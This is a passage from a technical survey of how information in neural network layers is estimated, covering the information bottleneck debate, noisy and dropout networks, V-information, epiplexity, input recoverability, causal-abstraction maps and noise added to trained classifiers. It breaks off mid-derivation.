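To test the claim about randomness, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on all the examples at every step instead of on random batches. The networks compressed about as much as before. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalized without compressing and others compressed without generalizing.

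The theory did better at predicting what happens to irrelevant information. When only some of the input numbers mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the others. But they lost it while fitting the data, not in a separate phase, and their total information about the input could rise at the same time.

None of this shows that ReLU networks keep more information than tanh networks, because the bins are equally arbitrary for both. Saxe and colleagues make a similar point with a family of linear networks that all compute the same function. The networks generalize identically, but their estimated information differs because the effect of the assumed noise depends on each network's internal scale.

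### Putting the noise into the network

In the noisy networks that Goldfeld and colleagues studied, every hidden layer adds Gaussian noise in the forward pass, so the data-processing inequality applies. At any moment in training, no layer can carry more information about the input than the layer before it. If estimates rise with depth, at least one of them is wrong.

To check that the noise doesn't change the network much, researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST eight times at each of several noise levels. Its hidden units used tanh, so their outputs ranged from −1 to 1 before the noise was added.

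| Noise during training and testing | Average errors on 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 |

Noise up to σ = 0.1 barely affected accuracy, but at σ = 0.5 the network misclassified more than a fifth of the images. For small σ, the activations pointed in much the same directions as those of the noiseless network, though less so in the middle layers.

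Goldfeld and colleagues then estimated I(X;T) as the difference between h(T) and h(T|X), with a method they call sample propagation:

1. Run each of n inputs through the noisy network once and record the activation at the chosen layer, just before that layer adds its own noise.
2. Place a Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each recorded point. The average of these n Gaussians approximates the distribution of T, and its entropy is the estimate of h(T).
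3. Run one input x many times with new noise in the earlier layers, and treat the recorded points in the same way to estimate h(T|X = x).
4. Average the results of step 3 over the inputs and subtract the average from the result of step 2.

The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no formula, so the method computes it by random sampling, which adds very little error. In the first hidden layer, step 3 is unnecessary because h(T|X) is the entropy of the noise. The method works better than a general-purpose estimator because the shape of the noise is known and only the centres of the Gaussians must come from data.

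### The number of samples required

For a layer of d units with outputs between −1 and 1, Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the average error of the estimate is at most

(8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n),

where c is a fixed constant. Four times as many samples halve this bound, and more noise lowers it because noise smooths out the fine structure of the distribution. The trouble is the term cᵈ, which grows exponentially with the width of the layer. A better method wouldn't remove it, since any good estimator of the entropy of a noisy activation needs a number of samples that is exponential in d.

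Even for the small network from the original dispute, the theorem required 4 × 10⁹ samples to keep the error within 10% of the vertical scale of Goldfeld and colleagues' graphs, or about 0.8 nat. They used 4 × 10⁶. With a thousand times fewer samples, the error bound is about 32 times higher, or roughly 25 nats. The entire scale is about 8 nats, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the published curves. The evidence for the curves is that adding more samples didn't change the results.

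### Compression as clustering

In a noisy network, I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of activations that an observer can tell apart. It falls when activations move so close together that their noise distributions overlap.

Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh neuron with noise of σ = 0.01 on four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four noisy outputs have the same distribution and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the four outputs separate and the information approaches 2 bits. Then the outputs for the first three inputs all approach −1, where tanh flattens out. The information falls to about 1.5 bits once two of them have merged, and to about 0.81 bit, the entropy of the label, once all three have.

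With much larger noise, the three outputs in the first class are never distinguishable, so the information rises steadily as the two classes move apart. The same movement of the activations can therefore appear as compression at one noise level and as a gain of information at another.

The original seven-layer tanh network behaved similarly. With σ = 0.005, the information in its fifth layer grew until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80. By the end, the activations had gathered in opposite corners of the cube formed by the layer's three units. With σ = 0.01, the activations still clustered, but the information hardly fell.

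Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most units from reaching the flat parts of tanh. The clusters and the compression both disappeared. This network was 98% accurate on new data, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the network without the penalty, error on new data began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. Compression wasn't necessary for generalization in this case, but we can't tell from one small network whether it helps in others.

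The experiments also showed that saturation, where a unit gets stuck at an end of its range, is only one way for activations to cluster, which corrects part of Saxe and colleagues' explanation. Compression also occurred in a version of the network without nonlinearity and in a small example with leaky ReLU units, which never saturate.

In the noisy networks, the entropy of the binned activations rose and fell with the estimated mutual information, although the values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies of noiseless networks had measured clustering. This was a real change in the geometry of the activations, even though the true mutual information couldn't change.

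They didn't estimate mutual information for the convolutional MNIST network. Even when they recorded only whether each unit's output was positive, the binned entropy was almost exactly the logarithm of 10,000, the number of images, in every layer and epoch, so nearly every image had its own pattern of signs. The evidence of clustering came from individual units and from distances between representations. After one epoch, images of the same digit were mostly closer together in the last two layers than images of different digits. The evidence linking clustering to mutual information therefore comes from the small networks.

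### Dropout as a source of noise

Few networks used in practice add Gaussian noise to every layer, but many use dropout, which in its usual form sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) asked whether this randomness is enough to make the mutual information finite.

Dropout, which sets random units to zero, doesn't make the information a layer carries about a continuous input finite. Suppose a layer has 128 units and keeps each one with probability 0.8. All the units survive with a probability of about 4 in 10 trillion. When they do, the layer is the same as in a network without noise, and it carries infinite information about the input. The average over all patterns of zeros is therefore infinite too, however small that probability is. Adilova and colleagues proved that for any random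 pattern of zeros, the information is either infinite or, if the pattern always cuts the network off from its input, zero.

Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each unit's output by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The information is then finite under mild conditions, which ReLU networks meet if the input and its density are bounded. The noise in a unit is proportional to its output, so making all activations 100 times larger doesn't reduce the relative noise. A network can still separate outputs by making the ratios between them large. With σ = 0.1, for example, outputs of 1, 10 and 100 are easy to tell apart. An output of exactly zero gets no noise, whatever the value of σ.

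This noise is part of the forward pass, so the DPI applies. In a network without skip connections, one layer of Gaussian dropout makes the information finite in every later layer. Adilova and colleagues measured information only at the first dropout layer, because everything before that layer is deterministic, so h(T|X) has a formula. They estimated h(T) from a mixture of Gaussians, much as Goldfeld and colleagues did.

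They studied two networks trained on MNIST and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In all three, their estimate of the information about the input fell during training, while a binned estimate did not. This is the opposite of what happened in the earlier dispute, where binning seemed to show compression that wasn't there. Either the compression under dropout doesn't come from clustering, or there were too few samples for binning to detect it.

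Adilova and colleagues say that their results neither confirm nor refute the original theory. They measured layers with up to 128 units, many more than any layer for which Goldfeld and colleagues estimated mutual information, so the accuracy of the estimates is uncertain. In another experiment, they used a form of dropout that learns its own noise level and penalizes information. With a small penalty, a full-sized network compressed, but one with a quarter as many filters gained information throughout training and ended at about the same level. Compression seems to depend on the size of the network as well as on the noise.

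Dropout also has a practical limitation. Since engineers normally switch it off after training, these measurements describe the network only while it is learning.

### Exact values in quantized networks

Rounding can replace random noise. If a network rounds its activations to a limited set of values and passes on only those, we can find the information in each layer by counting. Lorenzen and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks*.

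Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, and a layer maps them to 1,024 different rounded activations, each shared by four inputs. I(X;T) is then the entropy of the activations, 10 bits. The next layer can merge these groups of four inputs but can't split them, because it receives only the rounded values. The DPI therefore holds from layer to layer. It can fail when activations are binned only for the analysis, because the next layer still receives the unrounded values.

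The result is exact only for the chosen set of inputs, and it is informative only if inputs share activations, which they rarely do in a wide layer. In the MNIST experiment by Goldfeld and colleagues, the signs of the activations alone separated nearly all the images, so even rounding each unit to a single bit would have given a value close to the maximum.

### Why large values are hard to confirm

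A large amount of information is hard to measure, whatever the width of the layer. Suppose we sample n inputs and all n activations are clearly distinct. The layer then carries a good deal of information, but unless we know something else about the distribution, we can't tell from the sample whether the true value is ln n or a thousand times that.

McAllester and Stratos (2020) studied this problem in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. As Adilova and colleagues summarize the result, estimators that compute a lower bound on mutual information need a number of samples exponential in its true value. With fewer samples, they heavily underestimate it. MINE, a popular method that trains a small neural network to maximize the bound, has this limitation.

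If estimating a true value of I nats takes roughly eᴵ samples, then 10 nats takes about 22,000 samples and 100 nats takes about 10⁴³. The reads in Murphy's main GPT-2 model have an average rate of 600 nats, which would take about 10²⁶⁰ samples. Murphy's rate depends only on the noise, so calculating it requires no sampling, but no estimator of this kind could confirm that a read carries close to that much information.

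Binned estimates have a similar ceiling, the logarithm of the number of inputs. In a test by Adilova and colleagues with 50-dimensional data, the binned estimate reached this ceiling almost as soon as the bins became narrow. With one-dimensional data, the estimate was too low for wide bins and too high for narrow ones.

### From images to words in LLaVA

An estimator can give large values from a modest sample if it assumes the distribution has a particular shape. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, used this approach on two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They asked whether each layer's information about the answer is in the part that processes the image, in the part that processes the question, or only in the two together.

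For each layer, they averaged the image tokens' streams into one vector and the question tokens' streams into another. They shortened both vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, and then applied a learned reversible map that makes the values look more Gaussian. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution and used a formula to split the information about the answer into four parts: what is in both vectors, what is only in the image vector, what is only in the question vector, and what is available only when the two are combined.

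In both models, the information unique to the image was highest in the first layers and then declined. The information unique to the question rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the question's streams early on and does most of its later processing there.

The amounts can't be correct as bits of information about the answer. For the first model, the four parts total 14 to 32 bits in the final layer, depending on the task. The answer is a discrete label, and a label with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so 32 bits would require more than four billion different answers. A Gaussian formula doesn't include this limit, so its results can exceed it. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a proxy for tracking changes across layers, and the proportions may still be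 useful for that. But the part that requires both vectors is below 2% according to their abstract, while in their final-layer figures it is above 2% for every task and 11% for one.

The method adds no noise to the model, and the DPI doesn't apply between the averaged vectors because the next layer computes from the full streams, not from their average. Averaging discards most of what the streams contain, so the late rise could mean that information already present in the question's streams became detectable in their average.

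The same problem affects the paper's causal test. Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the image tokens in every layer. They predicted that the part unique to the image, the part requiring both vectors and the total would all increase. All three increased in two of the six tasks. In a third task, the part unique to the question rose by 9.5%. Blocking this attention can't give the question's streams new information about the answer, so the increase must come from the averaging and the Gaussian fit, or from estimation error.

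### Information about the answer in TALE

In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used estimates of information to explain why removing layers from a trained language model can, surprisingly, improve its accuracy on a particular task. Their method, TALE, tries removing each layer in turn, keeps the removal that gives the best accuracy on a set of validation questions, and repeats the process until accuracy falls too far. Removing one of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers raised its accuracy on a set of difficult school maths problems from 39% to 59%. With the questions split differently between validation and test sets, accuracy rose from 15% to 37%.

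To find out why, Naim and colleagues estimated how much information each layer contains about the correct answer. The estimate dropped sharply at many layers. When TALE removed its chosen layers, the estimate at the next remaining layer rose, so the researchers suggested that the removed layers act as bottlenecks that lose relevant information.

The information that the activations carry about the answer is finite even without added noise, because the answer is discrete. With four equally likely options, for example, it can't exceed 2 bits. The paper isn't entirely clear about how the researchers estimated this information. The main text names MINE, but the appendix describes a classifier trained to predict the answer from the activations.

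If these were true values of mutual information, the DPI would rule out some of the changes. The streams at all positions together form a cut at every layer, so their true information about the answer can never rise with depth. It shouldn't fall much either, since language models almost always give different prompts different activations. A single position's stream can gain information through attention, but a sharp drop there would still be surprising for the same reason. The changes most likely reflect how easily the estimator could extract the answer at each layer, which may well matter for the model's computation but isn't the same as how much information the layer contains.

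The estimate was a poor guide to which layers to remove. TALE removed only some of the layers where the estimate dropped, and removing all the layers where it dropped made the model perform very badly.

### A different explanation for the gains

*TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, withdrew the explanation. TALE had also removed layers that increased the estimated information about the answer, so the researchers concluded that mutual information doesn't explain the gains.

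They found instead that TALE helps only when the test questions differ from the data the model has adapted to. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, after which it scored 87.5% on a similar test. Removing layers did not improve that score. On maths questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, removing layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%.

A small transformer trained to predict the values of linear functions showed the same pattern under more controlled conditions. On functions with larger coefficients than those in training, removing a layer reduced the average squared error from 0.041 to 0.034. On functions like those in training, removing the same layer increased the error from 0.000008 to 0.012.

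Sharma and colleagues explain this in terms of the distances between activations. These distances were different for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and some layers amplified the difference. Removing those layers brought the distances closer to their usual values, which meant decreasing them in one experiment and increasing them in another, so TALE doesn't simply suppress large activations.

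The researchers also fitted a matrix that approximates what layer 23 does to its input and inserted the inverse of that matrix after the layer. Accuracy on high-school maths questions rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, almost as much as when they removed the layer (37.8%). Accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing when they instead inserted random matrices that changed the lengths of the vectors about as little as the inverse did. However, the inverse undoes everything the matrix captures about the layer, so the experiment doesn't separate the change in distances from the layer's other effects.

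## Information that is present and information that can be used

In RSA, a common encryption scheme, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, because anyone with enough computing power could work out the private key. By Shannon's measure, they therefore contain as much information about the message as the message itself. But an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer learns practically nothing from them. Decryption makes the message readable without adding information about it, as the data-processing inequality (DPI) implies.

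The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information about the label that a classifier can extract from it, but in a form that is hard to use. Much of what a neural network's layers do is make this information easier to use. Mutual information and overlap don't measure that change, because both assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with one who must choose from a set V of allowed decoders. A decoder f takes an observation x and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the allowed decoders can reach or approach:

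H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f[x](y)] over all f in V.

Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest loss without any observation. The V-information from X to Y is the reduction in loss that the observation makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The allowed decoders must include ones that ignore the observation, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, V-information is proportional to the variance that linear regression explains. V-information can also change when the observation and the target swap roles, since some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

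A small example shows how V-information can rise from one layer to the next. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ. A layer with two ReLU units computes h₁ = max(0, X₁ + X₂) and h₂ = max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1).

| X₁, X₂ | Y | h₁, h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose V contains only linear decoders, which compute a score s = aX₁ + bX₂ + c and assign Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The scores are c and a + b + c for the two inputs with Y = 0, and b + c and a + c for the two with Y = 1. Both pairs have the same average, so no weights can make the scores low for one pair and high for the other. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, the best decoder gives every input a score of zero, which is a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit, the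 same as without an observation, so the V-information is zero.

After the layer, a linear decoder can use the score k(h₁ − 2h₂ − ½), which is k/2 when Y = 1 and −k/2 when Y = 0. The loss therefore approaches zero as k grows, and the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information with Y is 1 bit both before and after the layer, while the information about the two input bits falls from 2 bits to 1.5 because the layer merges (0, 1) with (1, 0).

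V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that if the decoders' log-probabilities stay within a fixed range and V isn't too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N for N samples. Estimating large mutual information can take exponentially many samples. Some published estimates of mutual information, such as those that rose with depth in the work on removing layers from Llama, may be better interpreted as estimates of V-information.

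### What depends on the choice of decoders

V-information depends on both the activation and the class of decoders. With decoders that have their own hidden layer, the V-information about Y would be 1 bit both before and after the XOR layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an activation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with Y but little usable information. Linear decoders are a natural choice where the network's next step is linear, as when an attention head computes its keys. An MLP block can extract more information than a linear decoder, and the rest of the network can extract still more.

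Because V-information doesn't obey the DPI, it can increase from one layer to the next. In the XOR example, it rose from zero before the layer to 1 bit after it, so a low value at one layer doesn't show that the network has lost information.

V-information can exceed mutual information. Let X be a fair bit and let Y be 10X plus Gaussian noise of variance ½. Their mutual information is at most 0.69 nat. Suppose the allowed decoders, V, can only predict Y with a Gaussian of variance ½ and choose where to centre it. Without X, they have to fit one narrow curve to two distant peaks, and the fit is very poor. Learning X reduces the expected loss by 25 nats, which is the V-information. V-information can't exceed mutual information if V includes the true overall distribution of Y, as it does for a classifier with an adjustable constant in each score.

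### Epiplexity

V-information assumes that the observer has already found the best allowed decoder, however much data and computation the search takes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set a limit on computing time instead and measure what a learner could extract from a whole dataset. They consider every program P that can sample datasets and calculate the probability of a dataset X within time T. The best program P* minimizes

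|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

A string of fair coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model of it is a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of its output is only k bits, but Finzi and colleagues proved that the time-bounded entropy is close to n and the epiplexity close to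 a constant. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.) The generator therefore creates apparent randomness but almost nothing that a model could learn.

Classical information theory implies that deterministic processing can't create information. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to a fixed rule, to test whether this also holds for limited learners. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models quickly learned everything, and the data had little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and the epiplexity was high. The programs that generated the three sets of data were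 almost identical in length.

The order of the data shouldn't matter to an observer with unlimited computation either. The researchers tested the effect of order on models by training them on chess games, with either the moves or the final board position first. Putting the board first makes the moves harder to predict, and with enough computation this order gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the board first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

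Finzi and colleagues also argue that a model that fits its data can learn more than the process that generated the data. They produced sequences from random tables of transition probabilities and showed the models only part of each table. The generating program only looks up probabilities, but the models also had to learn to infer the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the models saw part of the table than when they saw all or none of it.

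More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, a model that calculated the intermediate rows did worse than one that predicted the final row directly when both were below a certain compute budget. Above that budget it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the short exact rule, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly.

Nobody can search through all programs, so these figures are estimated by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the training-loss curve and the final loss. If the loss starts 3 bits per token above its final value and falls in a straight line over a million tokens, the estimate is 1.5 million bits. Finzi and colleagues say this method is not rigorous. They also used a stricter method, which adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a teacher model and a student that learns from the teacher's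 samples. The stricter method is typically 2 to 10 times slower and gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

The theory proves less than the experiments suggest. It guarantees only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least with the logarithm of their size, which is a very small amount of structure. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it.

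Later papers have adapted epiplexity and pointed out some limits. According to *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that leaves out the resources used in learning, although the practical estimates do count training towards the time limit. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing estimators don't provide a per-batch training signal that takes little compute and that a network could optimize directly. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for two quantities, one based on limited computation and the other an ordinary mutual information, so published values aren't always comparable.

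Epiplexity explains how computation can produce data worth learning from, but it describes a dataset and a learner, not how much information a particular activation provides to the next layer.

### How much of its input a layer lets a decoder recover

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured what a chosen decoder can extract from single layers of convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small patch of its input. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for it, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Their score is

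R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches),

so a perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average patch scores 0.

Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the first scored close to 1.0 and the last 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet. Since each score concerns a layer's own input, a low score late in the network doesn't mean most of the original image is gone. The best predictor of a layer's score was how many input dimensions it had to compress into its output. Four similar layers of ResNet-50 scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the number of directions holding 98% of the variation in their input was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6 times the number of output channels, respectively.

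To see what training contributed, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones in 13 networks, including four trained on the smaller CIFAR datasets, and compared the scores. In ten of the networks, the trained layers were on average slightly less recoverable than the random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18. Copying the trained weights' directions (their singular vectors) into the random weights raised the score in 11 networks, while copying their pattern of strengths (the singular values) lowered it in all 13. No single property explained the difference in every network.

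These scores depend on the decoder. On a sample of layers, the researchers also tried decoders with a hidden layer of up to 16 times the layer's output width. They had required in advance that the score stop improving with width in at least 80% of cases, but it did so in only 63%. The larger decoders also fitted shuffled data too well in more cases than the researchers had allowed. The sign of the difference between trained and random weights was more stable and stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. Spiridonov and colleagues treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to trust, which rules out the averages for four of the 13 networks.

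They also compared recoverability with exact mutual information on nine-pixel black-and-white patches. Without noise, the mutual information would have been the same for practically every set of weights, so they added Gaussian noise to the outputs. The rank correlation between recoverability and mutual information was 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one. But when they compared weights trained for a task with random weights, recoverability with the linear decoder was higher for the more informative set in only 68% of cases.

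One reason for the disagreement is that R² gives most weight to the parts of the input that vary most. Suppose an input has one coordinate with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, and the output adds noise of variance 0.01 to each coordinate it passes on. A layer that passes on only the large coordinate has a recoverability of 91% and carries 6.6 bits. One that passes on only the ten small coordinates has a recoverability of 9% but carries 33 bits. Using the statistics of real patches, Spiridonov and colleagues also found that the more recoverable filters carried less information in 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters.

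### What goes wrong without a limit on the map

In a network without noise, nearly every input has its own activation, so an unrestricted decoder could identify the input at every layer, whatever the network had learned. Allowing any decoder is therefore not a useful remedy when a linear decoder underestimates the information present.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that experiments that change activations have the same problem. The paper studies causal abstraction, in which researchers propose an algorithm and test whether a network implements it. The test needs an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms an activation so that certain coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. Researchers apply the map to the activations for two inputs, copy one variable from the second into the first, reverse the map and let the network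 continue. The score is the share of cases in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map from activations to an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The theorem assumes a countable set of inputs, a different activation for every input at every layer, and at least one activation at each layer that leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Because each input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, calculate the variables itself, and turn every combination of swapped values into an activation that gives the required answer.

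Trained maps did much of this in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has to name the person receiving something, and the proposed algorithm had one variable, recording the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the score was almost perfect even for models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be matched to them. Random weights can't contain a learned procedure for the task, so the map must have supplied that procedure.

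The map's score was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences, so testing on new kinds of input can expose a map that has only learned its examples. Restricting the map to linear functions gave scores that followed the model's own performance more closely, though they sometimes exceeded it. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps had difficulty finding the relevant variables in the third layer, while nonlinear maps found them equally well in every layer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

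With noise in the forward pass, an activation no longer identifies its input with certainty. Even an unrestricted decoder makes mistakes, and how many it makes depends on the weights and the noise. If the noise is very small, though, the decoder can still recover nearly everything.

### Present, extractable and used

Information is present in an activation if some observer could recover it, however much computing power that observer needs. Exact calculations and successful reconstructions can support a claim that information is present. For example, SIPIT recovered every prompt from the hidden states of GPT-2 small, which showed that the states contained the prompts, even though SIPIT had to run the model repeatedly to find them.

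To claim that a given decoder can extract the information, researchers must test it on new data and compare it with a suitable control. The experiments by Spiridonov and colleagues support such claims about linear decoders, but don't show that the next layer reconstructs the previous layer's input. The network's task usually wouldn't require that reconstruction.

Claiming that the network uses the information requires evidence about what later layers do with it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that is present from information that is used, and cite two earlier studies of language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and Elazar and colleagues found that a decoder's accuracy doesn't necessarily show how important the information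 is to the model's behaviour.

Observing activations isn't enough to show which information a network uses. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always hold the same bit, and the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. Both coordinates predict the output perfectly, and any decoder works equally well on either. But if we flip one coordinate and leave the other alone, the output changes only when we flip the first. In a network this simple, we could see this from the weights, but in a large one we usually have to intervene, as Wang and colleagues did to find out which earlier heads affect the induction heads' keys.

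Interventions have limits too. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable an attention head, later components sometimes compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head did nothing. A large effect doesn't show what the component normally does either. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The effect of sudden silencing therefore comes partly from disturbing other regions. If the intervention uses a very flexible map, the map itself may produce the effect, as it did in the random Pythia models.

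### Limits that hold for every decoder

A limit on all decoders also applies to weak ones. If the total variation distance between a noisy activation's distributions for two equally likely inputs is 0.05, no decoder can identify the input more than 52.5% of the time. This applies to a linear decoder, the next block and the whole rest of the network, provided that all their information about the input passes through that activation. If noise hides an encrypted message this well, a later layer can't recover it, even with the private key. High overlap therefore prevents later layers from using the information, but low overlap doesn't guarantee that they can use it.

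This limit is safer to state in terms of total variation than V-information, because V-information can exceed mutual information if the allowed decoders fit the data poorly.

The objection about computing power also matters less for a single pair of inputs. With equal Gaussian noise in every direction, the ideal observer picks the nearer of the two exact activations, and a linear decoder can do that. The same is true of the von Mises–Fisher distributions that Murphy uses. So if two inputs have low overlap, some linear decoder can tell them apart, but it may work only for that pair. Computing power matters more when a decoder has to recognize a property that many inputs share. In the XOR example, a straight line can separate any two of the four inputs, but no line separates the two with Y = 1 from the two with Y = 0. Similarly, any two encrypted messages are easy to tell apart, but finding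 out which messages mention money would require breaking the code.

Overlap can still limit how well later layers recognize such a property. Suppose some inputs have it and others don't, and the TV is at most 0.05 for every pair with one input from each group. The distributions of the noisy activation, averaged over each group, then also have a TV of at most 0.05, because the difference in the probability of any event is an average of the differences for the separate pairs. If the groups are equally likely, no later layer can correctly tell whether an input has the property more than 52.5% of the time. The limit is weaker if some pairs are easy to distinguish. If 10% of the pairs have a TV of 1 and the rest have a TV of 0.05, the limit on the groups' TV rises to 0.145, and a later layer might be correct up to about 57% of the time.

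## Whether findings about a noisy network hold for the original

Most networks run without noise, so their activations have no overlap to measure. Researchers who want to apply the data-processing inequality (DPI) have to add noise. They can keep the trained weights, as Information Bottleneck Attribution does, but the later layers then receive values they never received in training. Or they can train the network with noise, as Murphy and Goldfeld and colleagues did, but the resulting network has different weights. In both cases the DPI limits what the noisy network can do, and conclusions about the original need further evidence.

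### Keeping the weights or retraining them

The argument for keeping the weights frozen is that the noisy network then has the same weights as the network in use. If g is the function that the later layers compute, adding noise η to an activation a gives g(a + η), which is the original function's output for a different activation. As the noise shrinks, the outputs approach the original ones. With more noise, though, g receives values that no real input produces. It was not trained on such values, so its outputs for them may not be sensible.

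Murphy argues for retraining with noise because ordinary training tests a network only at isolated points and leaves its behaviour around them unspecified. When noise is present during training, the network has to work over a whole neighbourhood of each activation, so the overlap between two neighbourhoods affects what it learns. The retrained models' predictions can stay close to those of the originals. But the overlaps are properties of the retrained model, and Murphy warns against concluding that an unmodified transformer has an "intrinsic probabilistic geometry".

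Results from a noisy network can mislead us about the original whether we keep the original weights or retrain. Suppose a network marks questions by raising one coordinate by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies that coordinate by 30. If we add noise with σ = 1 and keep the weights, an ideal observer can tell questions from statements only 52% of the time, although the original network uses the difference reliably. Retraining could raise the difference to 3 and lower the multiplier to 1. Without noise, the retrained network would compute the same function as the original, but with noise the observer would now be right 93% of the time.

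### Noise in frozen image classifiers

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, added Gaussian noise after every activation function in trained image classifiers without changing the weights. They ran each image through the network 1,000 times (100 times for ImageNet) and counted how often the network chose each class.

With little noise, the results depended on the image. The network still mostly classified a typical picture of a horse as "horse" at σ = 0.2, while its answers for an unusual one soon shifted towards "bird" or "airplane". Ren and colleagues define the escape noise as the smallest σ at which the original answer's share falls to one half. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average escape noise fell steadily as the researchers gave random labels to more of the training images. When they added noise to the input or the weights instead, the escape noise showed no consistent trend.

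Escape noise also correlated with an established measure of memorization, which is how much less likely a network is to classify a training image correctly if that image is left out of training. Measuring memorization directly requires training many networks, while measuring escape noise requires only one. Adding noise to the input gave similar correlations with memorization, so this result doesn't depend on adding noise inside the network.

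With a lot of noise, the image stops mattering. The proof uses two facts about ReLU: it scales with its input, and it never magnifies a difference. So for any vectors a and d, ReLU(σa + d) differs from σ · ReLU(a) by at most the length of d. Working through a plain ReLU network layer by layer, the noisy activation at layer ℓ is

σv_ℓ + r_ℓ,

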